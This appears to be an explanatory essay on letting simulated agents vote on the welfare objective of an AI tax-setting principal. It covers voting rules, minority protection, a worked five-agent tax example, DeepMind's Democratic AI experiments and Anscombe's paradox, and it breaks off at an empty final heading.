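# Letting agents vote on the objective of an AI-run economy: voting rules, social choice obstacles and minority protection

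## An economy whose AI policy-maker takes its goal from a vote

Economists and computer scientists build simulated economies to test taxes and other rules before applying them to real people. The simulated participants work, trade and earn, while a policy-maker sets the rules and adjusts them as the participants respond. In recent work the policy-maker is a learning program, which needs its goal written as a formula because it can't maximise something as vague as "make everyone better off". The formula has to specify how much a gain to one participant makes up for a loss to another. Usually the researcher writes it, but in a more recent proposal the participants vote on it, and the policy-maker then sets the rules it finds best for the winning formula.

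The proposal is attractive, but participants who lose the vote get an economy tuned, perhaps very competently, to a goal they did not want. Here, a minority means a group of fewer than half the voters, rich or poor, whose preferences on the question differ from those of the rest. How to give such a group some protection is mostly a question about voting rules, but the answer also depends on the system that uses the result of the vote.

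Terms vary between fields, so here the policy-maker is the *principal* and the participants are the *agents*. The *objective* is the social welfare function that the principal maximises, a formula that turns all the agents' utilities into one number. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* that "policy" can mean what a government decides or, in machine learning, the learned behaviour of any single agent. From here on, a *policy* is the set of rules that the principal sets, such as tax rates, and an agent's own behaviour is its *strategy*.

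### A planner with a fixed goal

The vote is easiest to understand by comparison with a system that has none. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a tax-setting planner and the taxpayers together. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Each taxpayer was rewarded for gains in its own utility, and the planner for gains in social welfare.

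The more complex of the two test economies is a grid world in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coin over ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it divides the revenue equally among the agents. It observes the market and what each agent owns, but not how skilled each agent is.

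Training of this kind is unstable because every change in the taxes changes what the agents are trying to learn. Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced a penalty for labour and then taxation, and trained the agents on highly random tax schedules before the planner began to optimise in earnest. With this training, the planner outperformed the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, the standard one in optimal-tax theory. In one four-agent layout, it did so by more than 8 per cent on one objective and more than 12 per cent on another.

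Agents would vote on objectives like those two. One was an average of the agents' utilities, weighted by the inverse of income so that poorer agents count more. (Zheng and colleagues call this "utilitarian", but below that word has its usual meaning, the plain sum of utilities.) The other was the product of equality and productivity. The researchers chose both objectives, and with ten agents in that layout the planner arrived at a different tax schedule for each. The ranking of the off-the-shelf tax systems also depended on the objective. The Saez taxes always did better than a stylised version of the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but often did worse on equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues consider it an advantage of their framework that the designer can choose any objective, but the taxpayers have no part in that choice.

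Researchers still build principals this way. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a principal to infer the agents' hidden traits, such as skill, from their behaviour. They set its goal as the sum of the agents' returns.

### Voting on values

The idea that a population could choose the goal and leave the means to something else predates these simulations. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government in which voters say what they want and speculators say how to get it. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) works through thirty-three design issues that the proposal raises. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact. Betting markets would estimate that measure twice for any proposed policy, once assuming it passes and once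 assuming it fails. Under the decision rule in Hanson's *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. He thinks that democracies adopt many policies that informed people knew beforehand to be harmful, and that markets use informed people's knowledge better than legislatures do, because the uninformed lose their money and stop betting.

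*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called Social Environment Design. As in Hanson's proposal, the agents vote on the objective, but an AI principal replaces the betting market. The ballots go straight into a voting rule, with no elected representatives in between. The motive is distrust of human policy-makers, who may put special interests or their own re-election before the public.

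Replacing the market with a single optimiser removes an important check on errors. In a market, many speculators correct one another's estimates, and any of them can profit from pointing out an error. The vote therefore matters more than in Hanson's scheme, because choosing the objective is the agents' main way to influence what the principal does.

### One round, step by step

A *round* is one vote followed by one period in which the principal optimises and the agents respond. It starts with the ballots. Each agent $i$ has a type $\theta_i$, which contains everything needed to work out how that agent ranks the alternatives. It reports a type to the voting mechanism, and it may lie. The alternatives form a set $W$ of welfare functions. The *voting rule* $f$ takes all the reports and returns one member of the set:

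$$w = f(\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_n), \qquad w \in W.$$

The first entry, $\theta_0$, represents the principal's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues include it so that the framework can express a built-in moral commitment, or an auction in which the seller cares only about revenue. In the auction case, $f$ ignores every ballot and still satisfies the definition. The framework therefore doesn't guarantee the agents any influence, because how much they have depends on the designer's choice of $f$.

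The principal then chooses a policy $\phi$, for instance a list of tax rates. The policy shapes the game that the agents play, including what they can do and what they earn by it. Write $\pi$ for the strategies of all the agents together and $u_i(\phi, \pi)$ for the utility that agent $i$ ends up with. Game theorists call this order of moves a Stackelberg game: a leader commits first, and the followers observe the commitment and respond. The leader's problem is to choose well in view of those responses:

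$$\max_{\phi} \; w(\phi, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\phi_0, \phi) \le \delta,$$

where $\pi$ is the agents' response to $\phi$, such that no agent could do noticeably better by changing its strategy alone. If several sets of strategies meet that condition, the equilibrium that Zhang and colleagues define is the one most favourable to the principal, which is optimistic.

The constraint keeps the policy within a distance $\delta$ of a starting policy $\phi_0$, where $D$ measures the distance between two policies. Trott and colleagues suggest that a policy may need to avoid frequent or dramatic changes, such as a doubling of tax rates, if people are to accept it. They add that a designer can impose such limits on a learning planner fairly easily.

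The agents then live under the policy for a number of time steps. Each observes only part of the economy and pursues its true preferences, whatever it put on its ballot. When the period ends, the agents vote again, and the new round starts in the state in which the last one ended. If a policy has drained an agent's savings or used up a shared resource, those losses carry over. The principal ignores these later effects because it maximises the current objective over the current round only. Zhang and colleagues leave a longer-sighted principal to future work. An agent that loses one vote can thus enter the next one worse off, and unless the winning objective happens to protect it, nothing in the principal's task gives the principal a reason to prevent this.

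### Three welfare formulas

Zhang and colleagues give three examples of what $W$ might contain. The *utilitarian* objective adds the utilities up:

$$w = \sum_i u_i.$$

A unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it, so a large gain to one agent can outweigh small losses to many others, or a heavy loss to one. The *egalitarian* objective looks only at the agent who is worst off:

$$w = \min_i u_i.$$

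Any gain to that agent, however slight, justifies any loss to the others, as long as none of them sinks below it. The *Nash* objective multiplies:

$$w = \Big(\prod_i u_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the $n$-th root does not change which policy is best, so maximising the product selects the same policy. The change in the product depends on proportional changes in utility, so doubling one agent's utility from 1 to 2 offsets halving another's from 10 to 5, even though the sum falls by 4. The formula makes sense only when all utilities are positive, because two negative numbers have a positive product.

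A designer may also add custom functions to the list. The slides for the group's conference talk, *Social Environment Design (SED)*, replace the list with a continuous family, the $p$-means, in which each agent votes for a number $p$. The $p$-mean raises every utility to the power $p$, averages the results, and takes the $p$-th root. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which leads to the same policy as the utilitarian sum. As $p$ approaches 0, the $p$-mean becomes the Nash objective, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, it becomes the egalitarian one.

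### What the framework leaves open

Zhang and colleagues offer a research agenda and prescribe no general voting rule, although how minorities fare depends on the rule. They point out that their framework does not require majority voting, unlike earlier work in which people chose between mechanisms by majority, and that this might allow a remedy for the tyranny of the majority. It might, but the framework also permits rules that let a majority override a minority. Their list of open problems includes algorithms that represent collective preferences "without overwhelming the minority views". They also leave open whether any rule could make honest reporting even approximately the best strategy for an agent.

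The group also reported no experimental results, explaining that its aim was to set out an agenda. It released code for one worked example, an apple-picking game in which a principal taxes the harvest. The framework therefore specifies what to assess (the set $W$, the rule $f$ and the limit $\delta$), but offers no findings on how any choice of them treats people who lose the vote. Later simulations have explored another form of accountable AI planner, in which agents elect a language model to the post and so vote on who sets the rules.

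### Five agents and a flat tax

An economy small enough to solve on paper can show every step from ballot to outcome. In addition to their grid world, Zheng and colleagues used a one-step economy of 100 agents, each of whom decides once how much to work. An agent's skill is its hourly wage, the planner returns tax revenue in equal shares, and utility is income after tax and rebate minus the disutility of labour. The version here keeps that form with five agents and a single flat tax rate $t$.

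Call the agents A, B, C, D and F. An agent with skill $s$ who supplies labour $l$ earns $sl$, keeps the share $1-t$ of it, and receives a rebate $R$. With half of squared labour as the cost of working, its utility is

$$u = (1-t)\,s\,l + R - \tfrac{1}{2}l^2.$$

One more unit of labour brings in $(1-t)s$ and costs $l$. The agent stops where the two are equal, at $l = (1-t)s$, and so earns $s^2(1-t)$ before tax. Only squared skill matters from here on, so let $a = s^2$, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for the five agents. The mean of $a$ is 4, so the average income is $4(1-t)$ and the rebate is $R = 4t(1-t)$. The agent keeps $a(1-t)^2$ of its earnings, and its labour costs it half that amount. What remains is

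$$u = \frac{a(1-t)^2}{2} + 4t(1-t).$$

To keep the formula short, the derivation assumes that each agent treats the rebate as given, although a fifth of the agent's own tax comes back to it. An agent that accounted for this would see that it keeps $1 - \tfrac{4}{5}t$ of each unit earned, and would work a little more. The effect is noticeable with five agents but nearly vanishes with 100.

The principal can now optimise each objective. For the utilitarian one, the values of $a$ add up to 20, so the sum of utilities is $10(1-t)^2 + 20t(1-t)$, which simplifies to $10(1-t^2)$. This is largest at $t = 0$ because the utility function makes a coin worth the same to F as to A. Moving a coin from one to the other adds nothing to the sum, while the tax that moves it discourages work. This result is specific to the example. If money mattered less to the rich, as it does in the grid world of Zheng and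 colleagues, a utilitarian could favour some redistribution.

Under the egalitarian objective, only A's utility counts, because utility rises with $a$ at every tax rate below 1. A's utility is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2 + 4t(1-t)$. Its slope is $3 - 7t$, so the best rate is $t = 3/7$, or about 0.43. Between that rate and one half, the rebate still grows, but more slowly than A's own earnings shrink.

The Nash objective multiplies the five utilities. Each of them factors into $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)\,(a + (8-a)t)$. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

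$$\sum_i \frac{8 - a_i}{a_i + (8 - a_i)t} = \frac{5}{1-t},$$

which has no tidy solution but is easy to solve numerically: $t \approx 0.219$.

| | Utilitarian, t = 0 | Nash, t ≈ 0.219 | Egalitarian, t = 3/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (a = 1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| B (a = 2) | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| C (a = 3) | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| D (a = 4) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| F (a = 10) | 5.00 | 3.73 | 2.61 |
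| Sum | 10.00 | 9.52 | 8.16 |
| Product | 7.50 | 14.55 | 9.35 |

The agents, the technology and the principal's competence are the same in all three columns. From the first column to the last, A's utility more than doubles and F's falls by almost half. Total income before tax also drops from 20 to about 11.4 because redistribution leads everyone to work less, though they benefit from the reduced labour.

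The limit on change can matter as much as the objective. Suppose the economy starts without a tax, the distance $D$ is the difference between two rates, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The egalitarian objective wins the vote. A gains from every tax increase up to 3/7, so the principal sets the highest rate allowed, $t = 0.1$, which gives A about 0.77 and F 4.41. If $\phi_0$ then moves up to the rate in force, the egalitarian objective has to win five votes in a row before the tax reaches 3/7. If $\phi_0$ stays where it was, the tax never exceeds 0.1, however the agents vote. Zhang and colleagues describe $\phi_0$ only as "some initial action", so a designer has to choose between the two readings. Either way, the limit protects whoever does well under the existing rules. Here it protects F, a minority of one, while A and B, who are also a minority, have to wait for a higher tax.

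Each agent's row of the table shows its *induced preference*, which is its ranking of the objectives by the utility it would get once the principal has optimised each one and everyone has adapted. A and B do best under the egalitarian objective, though B does nearly as well under the Nash objective. C does best under Nash, and D and F do best under the utilitarian sum. No objective is the first choice of more than two of the five agents. To know its own ranking, each agent has to predict three tax rates and how the four other agents would respond to them, so a vote meant to express values also depends heavily on beliefs.

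## What the ballot asks: objectives, weights, policies or policy-makers

The designer first chooses the question on the ballot. Agents can pick an objective from a list, set a weight between two objectives, choose among concrete policies, or elect a policy-maker. The question determines how much an agent has to predict before it can vote and how much the principal still has to decide after the count.

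### Four kinds of ballot

A list of objectives leaves the principal free to use any policy within its limits, including policies nobody had thought of when the agents voted. If skills or prices have changed by the next round, it can work out new taxes for the same goal. But the voters need to know what each formula does once a principal has optimised it, and they can't rely on the names. In the tax economy the utilitarian objective leads to no tax, while Zheng and colleagues use the same word for a formula that favours the poor. A list can also leave out an agent's best outcome. C's utility is highest at a tax rate of 0.2, which none of the three objectives produces, although Nash comes close at 0.219. If the list has three or more objectives, Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about combining rankings, also applies.

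Voting on a weight between two objectives allows compromises between them. In the apple-picking game of Zhang and colleagues, the principal maximises $\eta$ times the total harvest plus $1-\eta$ times the harvest of the agent with the fewest apples. In their simple version, $\eta$ is the average selfishness of the population, and no agent names a value for it. Each agent has a fixed selfishness between 0 and 1, which determines how much it cares about its own apples compared with those of the agents it can see. This method assumes that selfish agents want a productive economy, but agent A in the tax economy is entirely selfish and wants the egalitarian objective because it is poor. A designer who infers votes from a character trait can therefore record a vote that goes against the agent's own interest.

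Voters who do name a weight need to know how the policy changes with it. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that, with $p$-means, a small change in $p$ can lead to a very different policy. They compute a short menu of policies so that, for every $p$ up to 1, some policy on the menu reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score. In a public-health example with $\alpha = 0.60$, three policies were enough, and each affected age and education groups differently.

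A designer could put such a menu to the vote, but a policy that is nearly optimal under every objective can still be bad for a particular agent. In the tax economy, the Nash rate of 0.219 reaches 95 per cent of the best utilitarian score and 87 per cent of the best egalitarian one. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a menu for those three objectives needs only this one rate, so the agents have nothing to vote on. Agent F would get 3.73, whereas another objective would have given it 5.00.

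Agents who vote directly on policies don't have to predict which policy an optimiser will choose for a given formula, but they still have to predict how everyone will respond to the policy. If they voted on the tax rate itself, A would ask for 0.43, B for 0.33, C for 0.20, and D and F for no tax. The principal handles only details and enforcement, so it can do less harm to a losing group but can't adjust the tax when the economy changes. Whoever draws up the options also has considerable power, because they can leave out a compromise that a minority could have accepted.

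Voters delegate the most when they elect a policy-maker, as the simulated workers do in the LLM Economist. The winner chooses the policy, and also the goal unless the designer has fixed it. Voters have to judge how a candidate will behave in situations that have not yet come up. A candidate that wants re-election also has a reason to please the voters it needs and may neglect the rest.

### Predicting the optimised economy

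An agent that votes in its own interest follows its induced preferences. Even if it correctly predicts the policy each objective leads to, it can easily misjudge how everyone will respond to it.

Suppose C has to choose between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. It knows that the tax rates would be 0 and 3/7 respectively, but assumes that everyone will keep working as hard as they do without a tax. The average income would then stay at 4, so C expects a rebate of $4 \times 3/7 \approx 1.71$. It also expects to keep 1.71 of its own income of 3, and it subtracts 1.50 for its labour. This gives an expected utility of 1.93, more than the 1.50 it gets without a tax, so C votes for the egalitarian objective. Its actual utility at that rate would be 1.47, because all five agents would work less and the rebate would shrink to 0.98.

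C's mistake decides the election. With correct predictions, C, D and F prefer the utilitarian objective, which wins by three votes to two. If all five make C's mistake, A, B and C vote for the egalitarian objective, F votes against it, and D sees no difference. The egalitarian objective then wins, even though it leaves three of the five agents (C, D and F) worse off than the utilitarian one would.

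People make errors of this kind in the laboratory, and the design of the policy affects how much damage the errors do. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), participants voted between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would raise welfare. When the reform resembled the textbook tax on harmful behaviour, only 27.5 per cent supported it. Support rose to 41.7 per cent when the reform also included "priority" incentives, which are designed to appeal even to voters who misjudge how others will react. A reform that consisted only of priority incentives got 70 per cent. Most of the difference came from participants with biased beliefs. A ballot on policies can use this remedy, but a ballot on objectives can't easily do so, because the policy does not yet exist when the agents vote.

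The designer could instead publish a forecast of each agent's utility under each objective, since the principal already needs a model of the economy. Forecasts would spare the agents a lot of work, but would also give them all the same errors. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning applied to economic rules, points out that results from simulated economies are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted to data. If the forecast overstates how much a tax reduces work, every ballot will be biased towards low taxes, and counting more ballots will not correct the bias.

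### Interests and views of justice

An agent might also vote for the objective it considers fair, regardless of the effect on its own utility. Two well-known thought experiments describe how such a voter could reason, and they lead to different votes.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we make a moral judgement when we choose as if we had an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Such an impartial observer maximises expected utility, which equals the population's average utility because the chances are equal. In the tax economy, the average is 2.00 under the utilitarian objective, 1.90 under Nash and 1.63 under the egalitarian one. If all five agents voted as impartial observers, they would choose the utilitarian objective and so no tax, even though this is the worst of the three outcomes for A.

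John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), places the choosers behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own talents or position. He argues that they would protect themselves against the worst position, because their whole lives are at stake and they have no basis for assigning probabilities, even equal ones. A voter who reasons this way picks the egalitarian objective, which guarantees 1.14, compared with 0.50 under the utilitarian one. This only loosely matches Rawls's theory, which compares people by their share of "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, and gives basic liberties priority over economic gains. Harsanyi objected that anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street.

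Who ends up in the minority depends on whether agents vote for their own interests or for what they think is just. When they vote for their interests, they divide by skill, with A and B at one end and D and F at the other. When they vote on justice, rich and poor can be on the same side, and the losers may be agents who do well materially but think the result unfair. Mixing the two kinds of vote is riskier. If A votes as an impartial observer while the others vote for themselves, the utilitarian objective gets three first choices out of five, and no ballot represents A's interest. The voting rule can't correct for this because both kinds of vote look the same on the ballot. A designer can at least ask a clear question, either "which objective would be best for you?" or "which would you choose if you could turn out to be any of the five?", but can't force agents to answer the question asked.

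### Democratic AI: people vote on redistribution rules

The closest precedent with human voters is a DeepMind experiment (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). People voted on rules for sharing out money, and the researchers trained a neural network to design a rule that would win their votes. The voters were therefore choosing between concrete policies, the third kind of ballot.

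Players formed groups of four and played in blocks of ten rounds. In each round a player received some coins, put any number of them into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players. One "head" player received 10 coins every round, and the three "tail" players received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. If the rule splits the fund equally, a coin in the fund earns its contributor only 0.4 of a coin, so a selfish player contributes nothing even though the group gains from every contribution.

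Koster and colleagues took three rival rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, so starting rich or poor doesn't affect a player's share. In a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, if everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6 and each player receives 6.4. The tail players, who started with 2 coins, gain from this, but the head player, who started with 10, would have done better to keep them. In a first experiment with 756 players, tail players under the liberal egalitarian rule soon learned to contribute, but head players' contributions stayed flat. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time.

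To train the network, the researchers first built virtual players that imitated how people had played in earlier games. These players voted according to how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment, which the researchers had found best predicted human votes. The network then learned by trial and error to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in a simulated tournament. It treated all four seats alike and kept no memory between rounds, so it could not penalise a player for behaviour in earlier ones.

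In the second experiment, 2,508 new players voted on the learned rule. Each group played ten rounds under it and ten under one rival rule, and each player then voted for the rule they wanted in a paid final block. In a third experiment, 736 players compared the learned rule with one trained on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. The votes for the learned rule were as follows.

| Rival rule | All groups | Tail players get 2 coins | Everyone gets 10 coins |
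|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 56.8% | 70.7% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 43.5% | 64.5% |
| Trained on self-interested players | 57.2% | 55.4% | 47.9% |

The 54.5 per cent figure may be slightly too high. It comes from 951 votes out of 1,744, but the breakdown by endowment in the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), adds up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8 per cent. In the most unequal groups, the learned rule got fewer votes than the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues pooled those groups with the next most unequal and found no reliable difference in votes between the two rules.

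The learned rule resembled its closest rival. It paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which favoured the poorer players at the head player's expense, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. A tail player could earn a good return by contributing a few coins if they were a large share of what that player had, while a head player had to risk at least five coins a round to receive much.

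The rule trained on self-interested players went further and, in unequal groups, paid out mainly to the three tail players, who had three of the four votes. But the head players soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and the rule lost the vote overall. In the most unequal groups the head player held 10 of the 16 coins, so the majority needed their contributions. A minority has this kind of protection only if it has something to withhold. A poor minority would not, and none of the four experiments placed one poor player among three rich ones.

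Two features of the set-up also reduced the majority's power. Training rewarded every vote, including those beyond the number needed to win, so it pushed the network to appeal to the head player as well. The majority's choice also did not automatically take effect, although Koster and colleagues describe the contests as majoritarian elections. The probability of playing the final block under a rule equalled that rule's share of the group's four votes, so a lone dissenter still had a one-in-four chance of getting their way, and nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

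The players had played under both rules before they voted, which made their induced preferences much easier to work out. Koster and colleagues describe the voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". In a questionnaire after the vote, players' views of which rule was better for them individually were by far the strongest predictor of how they had voted, but their views of which was fairer, or better for everyone, also predicted it.

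A fourth experiment came close to electing a policy-maker. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for each vote they received. Groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 then played under a human referee and under the learned rule, without knowing which was which. The learned rule won 62.4 per cent of the votes. The human referees lost votes by treating the rich minority more gently than the rule did. They were less inclined to give the head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for generous contributions.

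Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding terms to the network's objective to protect minorities, as laws do. They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. That is reasonable for a dispute between one rich player and three poor ones, but a poor minority could still be outvoted.

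In later work the group dropped the vote from the training goal. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, trained a planner to maximise players' total earnings from a shared pool that shrank or recovered with their contributions. The rule that came closest to the planner on earnings gave each player money in proportion to what they had last returned. Under this rule 60 per cent of games lasted all forty rounds, but never with all four players still taking part, because anyone who returned little received little and could not recover. The trained planner shut people out often but briefly. It produced about 150 per cent more surplus than the proportional rule and shared it more equally, although it was not trained to promote equality.

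This is encouraging for minorities under a utilitarian objective, but only where the total depends on keeping everyone in the game. In the tax economy, the total doesn't depend on that, and the same objective leaves A with 0.50. The players also preferred a simpler, explainable imitation of the planner, so a vote between policies may depend partly on whether people can understand them.

### What a weight of one half means

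When voters choose weights, someone who cares equally about two goals can write down one half, but how the principal acts on that weight depends on the units in which the designer measures the goals.

In the tax economy the total utility is $10(1-t^2)$, and the lowest utility, A's, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2 + 4t(1-t)$. Let the agents choose a weight $h$ between 0 and 1, and let the principal maximise $h$ times the total plus $1-h$ times the lowest. At the best tax rate the slope is zero:

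$$-20ht + (1-h)(3-7t) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{3(1-h)}{7+13h}.$$

At $h = 0.5$ the tax is 0.11. Now suppose the designer writes "average utility" where the formula had "total utility". The average is a fifth of the total, so $4ht$ replaces $20ht$, and the solution becomes

$$t = \frac{3(1-h)}{7-3h}.$$

The same vote of one half now produces a tax of 0.27. Switching from the total to the average changes the policy only when the formula includes a second goal, so a designer could easily overlook the effect. To get the 0.11 tax with the average, the agents would have to vote for a weight of 5/6.

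When the objective uses the total, the result also depends on population size. If the economy contains twenty copies of each agent, the total is twenty times as large but the lowest utility stays the same. A vote of one half then gives a tax below 1 per cent. The apple-picking game also depends on population size, because its formula adds the total harvest to a single agent's harvest.

One remedy is to rescale both goals before weighting them, so that each scores 0 at the worse of the two extreme tax rates, 0 and 3/7, and 1 at the better. In this economy the solution is then $t = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-h)$, so a weight of one half gives a tax halfway between the extremes. This linear relation follows from the quadratic formulas and won't generally hold in a more complicated economy.

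| Formula, with h = 0.5 | Tax rate | A's utility | F's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total and lowest, 5 agents | 0.11 | 0.79 | 4.35 |
| Average and lowest | 0.27 | 1.06 | 3.44 |
| Total and lowest, 100 agents | 0.007 | 0.52 | 4.96 |
| Both goals rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 3.76 |

Rescaling is also a value judgment, because it makes the full range of one goal count as much as the full range of the other. If a limit on policy changes narrows the range of possible taxes, the scale changes, and votes already cast imply a different trade-off between the goals. The designer should therefore fix the units before the vote and show voters the tax that follows from each weight. Otherwise a minority could win a larger weight for its goal and then lose that gain when the units change.

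### When majorities on each issue add up to an unpopular package

Real policies contain many rules, and a designer might let agents vote on each separately. Suppose five new voters decide whether to tax each of three activities: trade, building and gathering wood. Each voter cares equally about the three questions and prefers whichever package matches more of its own answers.

| Voter | Trade levy | Building levy | Gathering levy | All three levies or none? |
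|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | None |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | None, 3–2 |

Every levy passes, yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three decisions and would rather have all three reversed. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. An assessor who looks at one levy at a time will find two losers each time, and may not notice that a majority of voters lose on two of the three levies.

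The Ostrogorski paradox concerns the choice between parties or packages. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) defines its simplest form as a case where a majority supports a party even though, on most issues, most voters disagree with that party. If one party in the example promises all three levies and another promises none, the party against levies wins, although a majority favours each levy. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) uses a broader definition, under which the package of majority decisions loses to some other package. Anscombe's paradox is then the extreme case, in which the package of majority decisions loses to its exact opposite.

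*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning sides contain at least three quarters of the voters on average. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to each disagree with more than half of the decisions, so more than a quarter of all individual answers must be on the losing side. In the table, the winning sides contain only three fifths of the voters.

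The result also depends on how strongly voters feel about each levy. If voter 1 cares more about the trade levy than about the other two together, it prefers all three levies to none, and the package passes by three votes to two. Yes-or-no ballots don't record strength of preference, so the designer can't tell from them whether the paradox has occurred.

A vote on objectives avoids separate decisions, because the principal derives every rule from one formula. But the agents are then like voters choosing between parties. If one objective leads to all three levies and the other to none, these five voters choose the objective without levies, even though a majority favours each levy.

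## Who votes and what their ballots express

Whoever designs a simulated economy also chooses its voters. The number of agents, what they want and how similar they are can determine the result before anyone votes. In the tax economy, the utilitarian objective beats the egalitarian one three to two, but it would lose four to three if there were two more agents like A.

### Written rewards and personas

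Agents trained by reinforcement learning want whatever their reward formula pays for. In the apple-picking game, Zhang and colleagues write the reward of agent $i$ as

$$r_i = \sigma_i x_i + (1-\sigma_i)\sum_j x_j,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the agent's selfishness, $x_i$ is the number of apples it has after tax and rebate, and the sum covers the agents it can see. With such a formula, the designer can calculate what each agent would gain from each objective and compare the answer with the agent's ballot. If the two disagree, the agent has mispredicted, learned badly or lied, and the designer can investigate which.

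A minority in such a simulation has only the wants that the designer gave it. The apple pickers all want apples and differ only in selfishness. None of them can object to taxation itself or want the orchard left alone. The simulation can therefore test only whether a voting rule protects outvoted pickers from losing apples.

Language-model agents can express a wider range of views, including objections that the designer never thought of. The designer gives each agent a persona, a written description of who it is, and the model generates what such a person would say. But a persona has no utility function, so the designer has to infer the agent's preferences from its statements. This is also a problem for the principal, whose welfare formula needs a number for every agent, on a common scale. Someone has to assign these numbers, and the agent may then vote against them. Nothing in the simulation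 can settle whether the ballot or the assigned utility better describes what the agent wants.

The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) proposes that language models could estimate people's preferences on policies those people have never evaluated. It also argues that, besides making the estimates accurate, designers have to choose at what level representation takes place, how people stay involved, and what safeguards apply before an estimate turns into political action.

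### Why the principal can't see types

Social Environment Design, by Zhang and colleagues, allows the state of the economy to include an agent's type, but the principal can't observe or directly change that type. The vote depends on the ban on changing types, because a principal that could rewrite them could score well on any objective by making the agents want whatever they already had. The principal could still influence types indirectly, because its policy affects events in the economy and the framework allows types to change in response to those events.

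In the tax economy, if the ban on observing were lifted and the principal knew every agent's skill, one policy would be optimal under all three objectives. The principal would drop the tax on earnings, so that everyone worked as much as under the utilitarian objective, and charge F a fixed 3 coins whatever F earned. Those 3 coins would be exactly enough to bring A, B and C up to 2.00, where D already is, and the charge would leave F with 2.00 as well. No other policy has a higher sum, minimum or product.

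The objectives conflict in this economy only because the principal can't see skill. It has to tax earnings instead, which discourages work. Real tax authorities have the same problem, because they observe income and people have good reason to understate what they could earn. When skill is hidden, A's utility under the egalitarian objective is 0.86 lower, and F's is 2.61 instead of 2.00. Hidden skill also means that a poor minority can't prove its need and that a rich minority is harder to single out.

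Ballots can reveal agents' types. If agents vote for their own interests when choosing among the three objectives, a first-choice vote for the utilitarian one shows that the voter is D or F. If the designer wants types to stay hidden, the principal should learn which objective won but nothing about who voted for it.

### The principal's own ballot

The definition of the voting rule does not limit the weight of the principal's own preferences. In the three-to-two vote between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives, a principal that preferred the egalitarian one could force a tie with one vote and win with two. A principal with $k$ votes decides any two-way majority vote in which the agents' margin is smaller than $k$.

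A designer could help a minority by fixing the principal's preference as egalitarian, so that its ballot always favors the worst-off agent. But the designer could also enter a preference that serves a commercial interest, the kind of influence the framework was meant to remove. If the principal is a trained model that fills in its own ballot, its preference may be an accident of training. An assessor can measure the effect of the principal's ballot by holding the agents' ballots fixed, varying the principal's, and counting how often the winner changes.

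### How language models fill in a ballot

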